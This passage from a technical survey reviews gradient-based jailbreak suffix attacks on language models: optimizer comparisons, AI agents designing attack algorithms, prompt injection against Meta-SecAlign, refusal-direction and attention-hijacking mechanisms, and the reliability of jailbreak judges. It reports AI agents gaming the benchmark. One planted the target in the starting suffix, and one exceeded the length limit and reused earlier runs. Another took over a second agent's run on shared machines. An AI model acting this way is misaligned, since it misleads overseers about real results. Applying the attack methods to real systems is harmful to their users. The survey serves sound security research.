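where w is the number of target tokens that the model currently predicts wrongly. With ten wrong tokens, S is about 22,000, which is hardly a restriction. With three it is about 20, and with none it is 1, so each mixture becomes a single real token. When S is not a whole number, some positions keep one token more than others. Like PGD, ADC tests the largest-weight tokens after each step.

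On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ADC succeeded on 96.2% of requests with the adaptive rule, but on 29.0% when it always kept one token, 62.3% with two, and none with three. ADC also adjusts the weights directly instead of computing them from scores with a softmax. Under a softmax, the gradient for a token's score is proportional to the token's weight, so a token whose weight is near zero can hardly regain it.

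Exponentiated gradient descent (EGD) multiplies each token weight by e^(−ηg), where g is the weight's gradient and η the step size, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The weights can never become negative, so EGD needs no projection to keep them valid. In *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) add a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the largest weight at each position. The penalty is 0.69 when that weight is 0.5 and 0.05 when it is 0.95, so it favors mixtures dominated by one token. EGD also tests the largest-weight tokens at every step and returns the best suffix it found.

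Biswas and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps on a smooth model, the basic update converges to a point where the gradient is zero. They ran a version that uses the Adam optimizer to adapt the step sizes, and the proof doesn't cover that version. Even where the proof applies, it concerns the mixture's loss and guarantees nothing about the real tokens nearby.

Soft-GCG (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026, *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*) uses GBDA's Gumbel-softmax but lowers the temperature during the search, for instance from 2.0 to 0.1, so each position's mixture ends up close to a single token. It converts the mixtures to tokens only once, at the end, by taking the highest-scoring token at each position.

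### The original comparisons with GCG

In the PGD experiments, each attack had 60 seconds per request on Vicuna-7B. Judged by a check for refusal phrases, PGD succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. PGD made 28.2 steps per second and GCG 0.3, although PGD's figure comes from processing 25 requests in parallel. Geisler and colleagues tried 128 settings for PGD on half of the test requests and report no such search for GCG. The four-point difference between PGD and GCG is too small to show that PGD found better suffixes in the same time.

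Hu and colleagues came closer to matching the compute. ADC adjusts 16 mixtures for up to 5,000 steps, and each step takes the equivalent of three forward passes per mixture, for a total of up to 240,000 forward passes. By their count, this is 93% of GCG's compute. They count a backward pass as one forward pass because an attack needs no gradients for the model's weights. If a backward pass counted as two, ADC would use about a quarter more compute than GCG.

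They also tested a hybrid, ADC+, which adjusts eight mixtures and, if that fails, runs GCG for 100 steps from the best result. These are the results on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Method | Maximum compute relative to GCG | Harmful requests | Exact strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| ADC | 93% | 96.2% | 32.6% |
| ADC+ | 67% | 96.5% | 75.4% |

ADC was far better than GCG at getting the model to comply, but worse at making it produce an exact string. Hu and colleagues found that ADC slows down once the loss is low, probably because its steps are too large. A short GCG search can then correct the remaining tokens, which would explain why the hybrid of the two more than doubled ADC's rate on exact strings. On two other models, ADC beat GCG at exact strings even without the final GCG search.

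Biswas and colleagues gave EGD and GCG the same number of steps, which favors GCG because each of its steps includes 512 exact checks. EGD still succeeded more often on Llama-2 (20.5% of requests, compared with 13.5% for GCG) and Mistral (60.0%, compared with 49.5%). EGD also led on MPT-7B-Chat, 45.5% to 43.0%, but GCG led on that model under a stricter threshold for harmfulness.

Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes on Llama-2, while GCG took 81 minutes on the same hardware and had a lower success rate. However, the success rates are weak evidence because they count any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. In another experiment in the same paper, a GCG suffix had a 76% success rate under this rule but 0% under HarmBench's judge. The rule also gave Soft-GCG a perfect score on the smallest Gemma 3 model, which had become incoherent.

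### Random targets

*Claudini*, published in March 2026 and later revised, removes several of these differences. Every method searched for a 15-token suffix that would make a model produce ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary, with no request in the input. Each attack could use 10¹⁷ FLOPs, enough for just under 300,000 forward passes of a 7-billion-parameter model on 25 tokens. This is close to the 256,000 loss evaluations in an ordinary GCG run.

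Random targets make it easier to judge the optimizer alone. With an affirmative target, a method can do well because its target wording suits the model or because its starting suffix already suppresses refusals. Neither advantage helps when the target is ten unrelated tokens with no meaning to exploit. The target is still reachable in principle, since the suffix is long enough to contain it and an instruction to repeat it, but no published method found such a suffix.

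The test used five models from 2023 and 2024. These are mean losses on targets that played no part in developing or tuning the methods:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG with LSGM | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| PGD | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
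| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| GCG with LSGM and LILA, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| AI-written design v53 | 0.72 | 4.17 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.85 |
| AI-written design v82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

The losses appear to be averages per target token, since a search that achieved nothing would have a total loss of over 100, and no method scored above 25. GCG's average loss of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1% for each target token, and a loss of 1.85 corresponds to about 16%. Most methods were therefore far from producing the whole target. Gemma-2-2B's low losses may partly reflect its size, because the same number of FLOPs allows more steps on a smaller model.

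PGD and ADC did no better than GCG on average. PGD can still be faster in practice, because processing requests in parallel lets it carry out its FLOPs in less time. *Claudini* also counts a backward pass as two forward passes, which puts relaxations at a slight disadvantage because they need a backward pass at every step. ADC's results varied widely between models. Untuned, it had the lowest loss of any method on Gemma-2-2B but did worse than GCG on Qwen and Llama-2. The result on Llama-2 agrees with Hu and colleagues' test on exact strings. The published losses do not include EGD, and Soft-GCG appeared after the study.

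Several methods published as improvements on GCG had higher average losses than GCG: MAGIC (5.18), DeGCG (5.33), Mask-GCG (5.62), ACG (6.43), Faster-GCG (10.83) and SlotGCG (11.24). These averages can make a method look worse than it is on most models. Mask-GCG had a loss of 12.34 on Gemma-7B, but on the other four models it was better than GCG or within about 0.2 of it. Faster-GCG had a loss of 3.93 on Gemma-2-2B and over 10 on every other model, which an unsuitable setting for its distance penalty could explain.

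### Tuning the baselines

To measure how much tuning matters, *Claudini* used Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, on the 25 best published methods. It gave each method 100 trials on Qwen2.5-7B, then tested the 12 most successful configurations on new targets and all five models.

Tuning lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, about a quarter. At default settings, only GCG with LSGM had a lower average loss than GCG, by 0.03. A new variant could therefore appear much better than GCG just because its developers had tuned it but not GCG.

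Tuning lowered the loss of LSGM combined with LILA from 3.43 to 2.51, still well below that of tuned GCG. But most of that lead came from Qwen, the model used for tuning. Tuned GCG did slightly better on Llama-2 and Gemma-2-2B, and its loss of 3.05 on Llama-2 was the lowest of any method on that model.

Settings chosen on one model can also worsen results on others. Tuning lowered ADC's loss on Qwen from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on the other four models, increasing the average from 4.47 to 6.03. Two other methods got slightly worse on average, and the remaining nine improved.

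### Designs by AI agents

The researchers also had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running as a coding agent, try to improve the search. It started with the code and results of the published methods. In each round, it proposed a new search algorithm, implemented it, ran it on a set of training targets and used the results to plan the next one. The agent wrote algorithms for finding suffixes, not the suffixes themselves. It had 100 experiments, first on Qwen, then on Llama-2 and finally on Gemma-7B.

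The first design combined GCG with momentum, LSGM and ACG's schedule and did poorly. The sixth combined ADC with LSGM and already had a lower loss on the training targets than the best configuration Optuna had found. LSGM was invented to improve GCG's shortlist, but ADC depends on the gradient much more directly because it has no batch of exact checks to correct a bad step. Most later versions changed only settings, such as the learning rate or the number of mixtures. One design had 46 such variants, including v82.

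Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 arrived at the same combination in a separate run. Kimi's best design had a loss of 0.24 on new targets for Qwen, compared with 0.26 for v82 in the same test. GPT-5.5 reached 2.10 without the shortcut described below, and GLM-5.1 reached 3.64, worse than a tuned published method at 2.45. So the result depends on the agent, but it didn't come from a single lucky run.

The designs' advantage also carried over to Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, which the agent had not used during development. But on Llama-2-7B, v53 and v82 did slightly worse than untuned GCG and much worse than tuned GCG, even though the agent had run 44 experiments on that model. Both designs are based on ADC, which also had trouble getting Llama-2 to output exact strings in Hu and colleagues' experiments. A final stage of GCG steps helped in those experiments, but neither design includes one.

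The agents needed the library of earlier methods to reach a low loss. Their best loss was 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 when they started from GCG alone. The researchers found no fundamentally new algorithm among the agents' designs. They describe the agents' methods for escaping local minima as the main source of new ideas, but v82 uses none of these methods. They consider the results a lower bound on what research agents can do, partly because the agents had to run a complete attack to test each idea. *Heads of Security*, a paper on a defense against prompt injection, has since used the same loop to develop an attack on that defense.

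Some designs lowered the loss without improving the search. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that the ten-token target fits in a 15-token suffix and put it in the starting suffix. The design reached a loss of 0.04 on new targets, and the researchers excluded it from the main comparison. In another run, once real progress had stopped, Claude lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, searched for lucky random seeds and started from suffixes found in earlier runs. The training loss fell sharply, but the gains did not carry over to new cases. In the run with GCG alone, GPT-5.5 found a Claude run on the same computers and tried to build on its solutions, so the researchers returned the GPT-5.5 run to an earlier point.

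### From low loss to successful attacks

A method that reaches a low loss on random tokens may not be good at eliciting harmful replies. Nine of the 33 methods had parts designed for jailbreaking, such as penalties for refusals or rewards from a judge, and the researchers removed or replaced most of these. In REINFORCE-GCG, for example, they replaced the judge's ratings with the share of target tokens that a reply matched, which is nearly always close to zero when the target is random. Its average loss of 15.97 is therefore weak evidence of how well it works as a jailbreak. The researchers reduced TAO-Attack to its rule for choosing swaps.

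To find out whether the low losses led to successful attacks, the researchers tested the methods on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that a model is supposed to process. The target was Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in untrusted material. Each attack added a 20-token suffix to an injected instruction and succeeded if the model printed one harmless word instead of doing the user's task. The test used 50 tasks and allowed ten times as much compute per attack on the 70-billion-parameter model as in the random-target test.

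The best designs by Claude and Kimi succeeded on all 50 tasks, while the best tuned baseline succeeded on 82%. The March version of the paper reported 56% for the best baseline, so the size of the agents' lead depends heavily on the baseline used. On the 8-billion-parameter model, Kimi's best design succeeded on 92% of tasks and Claude's on 84%. GPT-5.5's shortcut did worse than the tuned baseline, as expected if it had improved only the score. In a separate test, agents' designs also beat existing attacks on an open-weight safety classifier.

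In the prompt-injection tests, the designs worked on a task and a model that the agents had not used in development. These results may overstate what an attacker could do by typing, because the researchers fed token IDs directly to the model and did not check whether each suffix kept the same tokens when converted to text and back.

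## What a suffix does inside the model

A GCG run returns a string and its loss, but not the reason the string makes a model answer. To find out why, researchers have examined activations, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token at each layer. Comparing activations with and without a suffix yields only correlations, which are hard to interpret because a suffix changes thousands of numbers at once. Researchers get stronger evidence from interventions, in which they alter one part of the activations and check whether the answer changes.

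### The refusal direction

The direction that IRIS penalizes during its search comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Arditi and colleagues ran 13 chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed the difference between the two groups' average activations at every layer, for each template token between the request and the reply, and treated each difference as a candidate direction. For each model, they chose the candidate that best prevented refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little other effect on the model.

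Removing the direction from an activation x means subtracting the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to a length of 1. If r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (2, 1), then r̂ · x is 2, and x′ is (0.8, −0.6). The new activation has no component along r̂, and whatever was at right angles to r̂ stays the same.

The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction at every layer and token made them refuse far fewer and often give unsafe answers. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests, including one about the health benefits of yoga. These interventions show that the direction causally affects refusal.

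The system prompt can also prevent compliance. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, removing the direction led to harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without the default system prompt, but only 22.6% with it. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The system prompt made little difference on the Qwen models.

### How suffixes affect the direction

Arditi and colleagues tested one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. Activity along the refusal direction was high for the plain instructions and stayed high with random suffixes, but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix. Extra text alone therefore doesn't explain the drop, but one suffix on one model is a very small sample.

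Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four models. They tried every suffix on requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model, and measured how far each suffix pushed the activations away from the refusal direction. With the other factors at their average values, a one-standard-deviation increase in this push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama-3.2-1B and by 21 to 37 on the other three models. Movement at right angles to the refusal direction mattered less, and after they accounted for the push, it was associated with more success on two models and less on the other two.

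The push leaves much of a suffix's success unexplained. On Vicuna-13B, how strongly the request itself activated the refusal direction mattered more. On Llama-3.2-1B, the measured factors together accounted for only about 19% of the variation in success.

Ball and colleagues then added a term to GCG's loss that rewards the push. On Llama-3.2-1B, the share of successful pairs rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best weight but fell below 1.4% at the two largest weights. The effect is in the expected direction but small. IRIS's refusal penalty had a much larger effect on Llama-3, although the model and test were different.

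### Searching without a target string

If suppressing the refusal direction is enough, a search should work without the target string. Cakar and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with activation-guided GCG, which keeps GCG's token swaps but replaces the loss with a measure of activity along the refusal direction. They compared five such losses on Llama-2-7B-Chat, running 200 steps with each loss to find a shared suffix. Four reduce the activity toward zero at different places, and the fifth pushes it below zero.

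| Suffix or intervention | No refusal phrase | Harmful, by HarmBench's judge |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% |
| Toward zero, one token at one layer | 84% | 4% |
| Below zero, one token at one layer | 81% | 3% |
| Toward zero, all tokens at one layer | 81% | 1% |
| Toward zero, one token at all layers | 76% | 0% |
| Toward zero, all tokens at all layers | 91% | 1% |
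| Direction removed from the activations | 98% | 62% |

Because the broadest loss did best in the first column, Cakar and colleagues suggest that refusal is spread across layers and positions. They also acknowledge that a broader loss may instead give the search a more useful gradient. The second column doesn't support their ranking. The first is a poor measure of success, since 39% of the replies without a suffix passed it and none of those were harmful.

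The comparison also isn't evidence against a single refusal direction, because all five losses use the same direction, taken from layer 14. They can at most show where it acts. The paper also proposes that larger models may encode refusal in more dimensions, because attacks succeeded less often on larger Gemma 3 models. But those attacks used Soft-GCG with a target string and didn't measure the refusal direction. Llama-2's resistance under its system prompt is better evidence that one direction isn't the whole mechanism.

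The best suffix reached 4% in the second column, while removing the direction reached 62%. Either 200 steps were too few to suppress the direction, or suppressing it with a suffix often leads to a reply that neither refuses nor helps. Akar's experiments suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. Akar first added a chosen direction to the activations at the template tokens before the reply, then searched for a suffix that produced the same activations there. Adding a direction for answering in German made Gemma-2-2B answer 90% of 30 prompts in German, and suffixes made it do so for 87%.

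Suffixes optimized to match activations with the refusal direction reversed avoided refusal phrases on 91% of 22 harmful requests, but HarmBench's judge classified only 27% of the replies as harmful. Even reversing the direction directly in the activations reached only 50%. Some suffixes matched the intended activations closely and still failed, so this kind of search can meet its objective without producing a jailbreak.

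Akar also got the model to answer in German without a suffix, by measuring how each suffix changed the activations, averaging these changes over the 30 prompts, and adding the average at double strength. This worked on 80% of the prompts. The 30 different suffixes therefore had similar enough effects for one set of vectors to reproduce most of what they did.

### Attention hijacking

A suffix can influence later tokens only through attention. At each token, an attention head weights that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mix of their information to the current activation. In the Qwen test, Arditi and colleagues examined the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally gave most of their weight to the request. With the adversarial suffix, their weight moved to the suffix and they contributed much less to that direction.

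Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the importance of this path by blocking it in 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma 2 2B. When they prevented the template tokens just before the reply from attending to the suffix, the attacks consistently failed. Preventing the reply's opening words from attending to the suffix only occasionally made the attacks fail. Even when they wrote an affirmative opening into the reply themselves, blocking the template tokens' attention to the suffix still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes, so the suffix does more than produce that opening.

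They also copied the attention output at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. The copied output includes information from the request as well as the suffix, so the test shows where the decisive change occurs but not how much of it comes from the suffix.

To measure that share, they defined a dominance score for any group of tokens:

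dominance = (contribution of the group · total attention output) / (length of the total)²

The scores of all the tokens sum to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) at the last template token and the request contributes (1, 1), for a total of (4, 2). The suffix's score is then 14/20, or 0.7, and the request's is 0.3. In the upper half of Gemma's layers, GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including hand-written jailbreaks, an effect Ben-Tov and colleagues call hijacking.

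Suffixes that hijacked the model more strongly also tended to be more universal. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between a suffix's average dominance at layer 20 and the share of requests it worked on was 0.55, which leaves most of the variation between suffixes unexplained. There was no such correlation in the first and last layers. The pattern persisted when dominance was measured only in attacks that the model had refused, so strong hijacking isn't merely a by-product of compliance.

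Strengthening hijacking raised the success rate, and weakening it lowered the rate. When the search rewarded attention from the template tokens to the suffix, the average suffix made for a single request worked on 20.9% of requests to Gemma, up from 11.2%, and on 9.5% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, up from 2.1%. The gain on Qwen2.5 1.5B was smaller, from 35.1% to 38.6%. Weakening the strongest attention links from the user's message to the template tokens reduced GCG's success from 60% to between 9% and 24% on the three models.

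### AttnGCG

An earlier attack had already added attention to GCG's loss. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *AttnGCG*, noticed that attention to the suffix rose along with the success rate during a GCG run on Llama-2-7B-Chat, while attention to the request and system prompt generally fell. Their loss is

loss = w₁ × target-string loss − w₂ × average attention to the suffix

where w₁ and w₂ are weights. They measure attention in the last layer, from the target tokens to the suffix.

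On 100 AdvBench requests, with 500 steps for each method, the average success rate across seven models from 2023 and 2024 rose from 64.3% to 70.6%, as judged by GPT-4. All seven models improved, though some by only a few requests. For suffixes shared by 25 requests, average success on new requests rose from 80.3% to 91.7%. This larger gain is less certain than it looks because shared suffixes vary a great deal between runs.

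These results show that rewarding attention helps the search, but not that attention in the last layer causes the improvement. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the path from the suffix to the reply's opening was seldom critical, and that hijacking in the last layers was unrelated to universality. AttnGCG may work because suffixes that attract attention in the last layer also attract it in earlier layers, at the template tokens.

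An attack can also draw too much attention away from the request. Wang and colleagues found that under AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable prompts, the request received less than a third of the attention it received under AttnGCG, but AutoDAN succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 58% for AttnGCG. They attribute AutoDAN's lower success rate to irrelevant answers, and say the target-string loss in AttnGCG keeps the reply on topic.

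### Features or noise?

Neither account explains what in a suffix produces this effect. One view is that gibberish lies so far from the text used in safety training that the model processes it unpredictably. Another is that the string carries something meaningful to the model, even if people can't read it. The second view comes from work on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed attacks on these classifiers to patterns that help predict the right label but are fragile and incomprehensible to people.

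In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this view on language models by making suffixes from harmless data. They collected 1,000 ordinary prompts with answers written as poems, and another set with answers organized point by point. For each set, they used a continuous relaxation to find one suffix that made a model answer in that style, then added the suffix to 520 harmful requests.

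On Llama-2-7B-Chat, both suffixes produced their style on about 87% of harmless prompts. The point-by-point suffix also produced harmful answers to 67.8% of the harmful requests, while the poem suffix produced none. A suffix can therefore break refusals without any harmful text in its training data, but reliably producing a style isn't enough to do so. Suffixes that produce structured answers may be more effective because many harmful requests ask for instructions, which models usually write as steps.

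Fine-tuning gave a similar contrast without a suffix. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, complied with 72.7% of harmful requests after training on the harmless point-by-point answers, but with 4.9% after training on the poems. Strange input can't explain this difference, since the requests contained no gibberish.

The evidence that ordinary jailbreak suffixes carry such features is weaker. Zhao and colleagues made suffixes from harmful examples and found several that also changed the style of harmless answers. One produced bullet points, and another made the model repeat itself. They didn't use GCG to make the suffixes, and they acknowledge that not every suffix produced a recognizable style.

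*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared suffixes using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Suffixes made on different models had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.36 in their most active features, compared with 0.09 between suffixes and random text. If each text had 100 such features, two suffixes would share about 53, and a suffix and random text about 17. The suffixes are therefore not arbitrary noise, but the overlap is only a correlation. Some of the shared features may respond to the look of optimized gibberish without affecting refusal.

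### How the accounts fit together

The attention and refusal-direction accounts mostly describe successive steps of one process. The attention heads that normally carry information about harm from the request to the end of the prompt attend to the suffix instead, which weakens activity along the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues observed both changes in the same eight heads.

The feature account concerns what the suffix supplies in place of the request. Zhao and colleagues' results also fit the attention account. When they used freely adjustable embeddings instead of tokens, the model's final activations with the poem suffix nearly matched those for the harmful request alone (correlation 0.95). With the point-by-point suffix, the activations resembled those for the suffix alone (correlation 0.78). The poem suffix may have failed because it didn't displace the request.

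The accounts disagree more clearly about whether the model still registers the request as harmful. In a separate 2023 paper, Zou and others found that adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's internal representation of harmfulness, whereas Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction. Both findings can be true if a model represents harm separately from the decision to refuse. The method for finding the refusal direction can't show whether it does, because it compares harmful instructions with harmless ones, which differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses them.

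## Success rates across models

GCG's success rate depends on the model, the search and the judge. The same suffixes can score 74% under one judge and 24% under another, and stopping the search too early can make a vulnerable model look safe.

### How judges decide

Early studies mostly counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals, a rule taken from the original GCG experiments. In the soup example, a warning that hot soup scalds would count as a success, and so would gibberish. The rule can also wrongly fail a reply that apologizes and then gives the recipe.

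*HarmBench* found that changing the number of tokens a model may write could change the success rate measured by the rule by up to 30%, presumably because a longer reply has more room for a listed phrase. It fixes the length at 512 tokens and replaces the rule with a judge model fine-tuned from Llama 2. *HarmBench* also found that many judges from earlier papers did badly on three kinds of tricky reply: a refusal followed by compliance, a harmless paragraph on a random subject, and a harmful answer to a different request.

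*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 replies. The false positive rate is the share of unsuccessful attacks and harmless exchanges that a judge counted as jailbreaks, and the false negative rate is the share of real jailbreaks it missed.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
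| Refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B, custom prompt | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The phrase rule did much better on another sample, for which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports about 80% agreement and 23% false positives. The difference probably comes from 100 harmless exchanges that Chao and colleagues included to test for oversensitive judges. Their percentages imply that 190 of the 300 replies were not jailbreaks and that the rule misjudged 122 of these. An ordinary answer to a harmless question rarely contains a refusal, so the rule tends to count it as a jailbreak. If it did so for all 100 harmless exchanges, it misjudged only 22 of the other 90, or 24%.

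False positives distort the results most when an attack rarely works. If a judge has a 23% false positive rate and a 9% false negative rate, an attack that succeeds on 40% of requests would have a measured success rate of 0.40 × 0.91 + 0.60 × 0.23, or about 50%. For an attack that succeeds on 4% of requests, the measured rate would be about 26%.

Judge models are more accurate than the phrase rule, but their accuracy varies between samples. HarmBench's judge agreed with human labels 88.3% of the time in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), and 82.0% and 90.0% in two tests in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026). JailbreakBench's judge did worse in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* on a sample without outright refusals, where about a third of the replies it marked as jailbreaks were not jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that judges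 can fail on attacks, models and requests unlike those used to validate them, and that improbable strings like GCG's suffixes can confuse the judges.

### One attack under several judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran GCG for 250 steps, with the original batch of 512, on 50 AdvBench requests. They sampled one reply per request and scored it with the phrase rule, a classifier trained on human preferences between replies, and Qwen3-30B. Qwen3-30B used the rubric from the StrongREJECT benchmark, which gives refusals zero and rates other replies on how specific and convincing they are. The rates in parentheses are for the same requests without a suffix.

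| Model | Refusal phrases | Preference classifier | Qwen3-30B with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34% (0%) | 4% (0%) | 18% (0%) |
| Vicuna 7B | 90% (30%) | 36% (4%) | 34% (24%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% (8%) | 24% (0%) | 28% (0%) |

Vicuna had the highest GCG success rate under all three judges, but under the rubric the suffixes raised its rate by only 10 percentage points over plain requests. They raised the rate by 18 points on Llama 2 and 28 on Qwen3-8B, the newest of the three models. These differences are rough because each request counts for two points, but they show why a GCG success rate should be reported alongside the rate without a suffix.

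Among the eight attacks in the study, GCG had the joint fourth-highest average success rate under the phrase rule, the third-highest under the classifier and the fourth-highest under the rubric. Its rank stayed fairly stable even though its rate fell from 66% under the phrase rule to 27% under the rubric. Translating requests into languages with little training data fell from first under the phrase rule, at 96.0%, to last under the rubric, at 2.7%. Many of the replies only translated the request back into English. These replies contain no refusal but don't help the attacker.

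Success rates also varied widely by judge when more replies were allowed per request. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each unmodified request from Llama 2 and counted a request as a success if any reply passed. The rate was 100% under the phrase rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric. One team member read the replies informally and estimated the rate at about 42%.

*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) reports an even wider range for I-GCG, Jia and colleagues' attack with merged swaps. A judge model decided whether each reply from Qwen2-7B-Instruct complied with the request. The success rate was 6% with Qwen 3.5 9B as the judge, 10% with Ministral 3 8B and 88% with Gemma 4 12B. The paper attributes the gap to the judge alone, but each judge also took part in its own run of the attack, so the three scored different replies.

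A more structured procedure narrowed the range to between 36% and 48%, compared with 78% under the phrase rule. The judge model receives only the reply, predicts what request it answers, then checks whether the prediction matches the original request better than similar decoys do. On human-labeled replies, this method rarely classified a refusal as a jailbreak but missed many real jailbreaks, so the 36% to 48% range is more likely too low than too high.

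### Model size

In 2024, *HarmBench* compared 18 attacks on 33 models and defenses. It found that no attack worked well on every model and that robustness did not depend on model size. GCG's overall success rate on the Llama-2 chat models was 32.5% at 7 billion parameters, 30.0% at 13 billion and 37.5% at 70 billion. These models belong to one family, so comparing them tests the effect of size better than comparing models from different developers.

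JailbreakBench, from the same year, contains 100 requests, 55 of them new, chosen to avoid the near-duplicates in AdvBench. It also includes a harmless counterpart for each request, to detect models that refuse too much. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reports that the harmful requests, sent without an attack, have a considerable success rate on older models and sometimes succeed on newer ones, possibly because current safety policies no longer forbid everything on the list.

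Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, found that success fell with size. They averaged ten runs with different random seeds and used GPT-4o as a second judge:

| Model | AdvBench, refusal phrases | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Coding requests, refusal phrases | Coding requests, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 92.7% | 66.1% |
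| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not used | 4.0% | not used | 12.3% |

On AdvBench, the phrase rule gave success rates about 30 percentage points higher than GPT-4o did for both smaller models. Tan and colleagues did not use the rule on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before answering, because its reasoning rarely contains the listed phrases.

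Success rates fall as model size increases, but this doesn't establish that size is the cause. Each model comes from a different developer with its own safety training, and only the largest reasons before answering. Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models have more complex loss landscapes, where a search gets stuck more easily, but they did not measure this. They also ran only 200 steps with 100 candidates each, or 20,000 loss evaluations, about 8% of the number used in the original GCG experiments. This limit would make a model that takes longer to attack look especially robust.

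GPT-4o wrote 100 coding requests for harmful scripts from a single example. By GPT-4o's judgments, the coding requests succeeded more often than AdvBench requests on all three models, but the 3.5-point difference on Qwen is within the variation between runs. Tan and colleagues conclude that attackers can exploit reasoning itself. This can't be the whole explanation, because the largest gap, 23.5 points, was on Llama-3.2-1B, which has no separate reasoning stage. They also suggest that harmful intent is harder to recognize in a request for code, which fits the results on all three models better.

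One version of GCG chooses tokens and suffixes with some randomness. On Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the AdvBench success rate from 68.7% to 73.6% under the phrase rule but lowered it from 39.9% to 37.8% when GPT-4o judged the responses. Both changes are within the variation between runs, but a researcher using only the phrase rule might have reported an improvement.

### Success against effort

Ehghaghi and colleagues replace the single success rate with a curve. Its horizontal axis is the average compute spent per request, in FLOPs, and its vertical axis is the share of requests with at least one harmful reply so far. One can then read off how much compute an attack needs to succeed on half the requests. They compared GCG with a template attack, which wraps the request in a randomly chosen hand-written jailbreak at each try. Both had ten tries at 200 HarmBench requests, and for GCG each step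 counted as a try. Compute is in units of 10¹² FLOPs:

| Model | GCG, compute to 50% | GCG, final rate | Templates, compute to 50% | Templates, final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 | 99% | 8 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 174 | 81% | 13 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 400 | 73% | 23 | 94% |
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised training only | not reached | 31% | 52 | 50% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 521 | 52% | 41 | 67% |
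| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 504 | 54% | 26 | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached | 36% | 21 | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189 | 67% | 25 | 83% |

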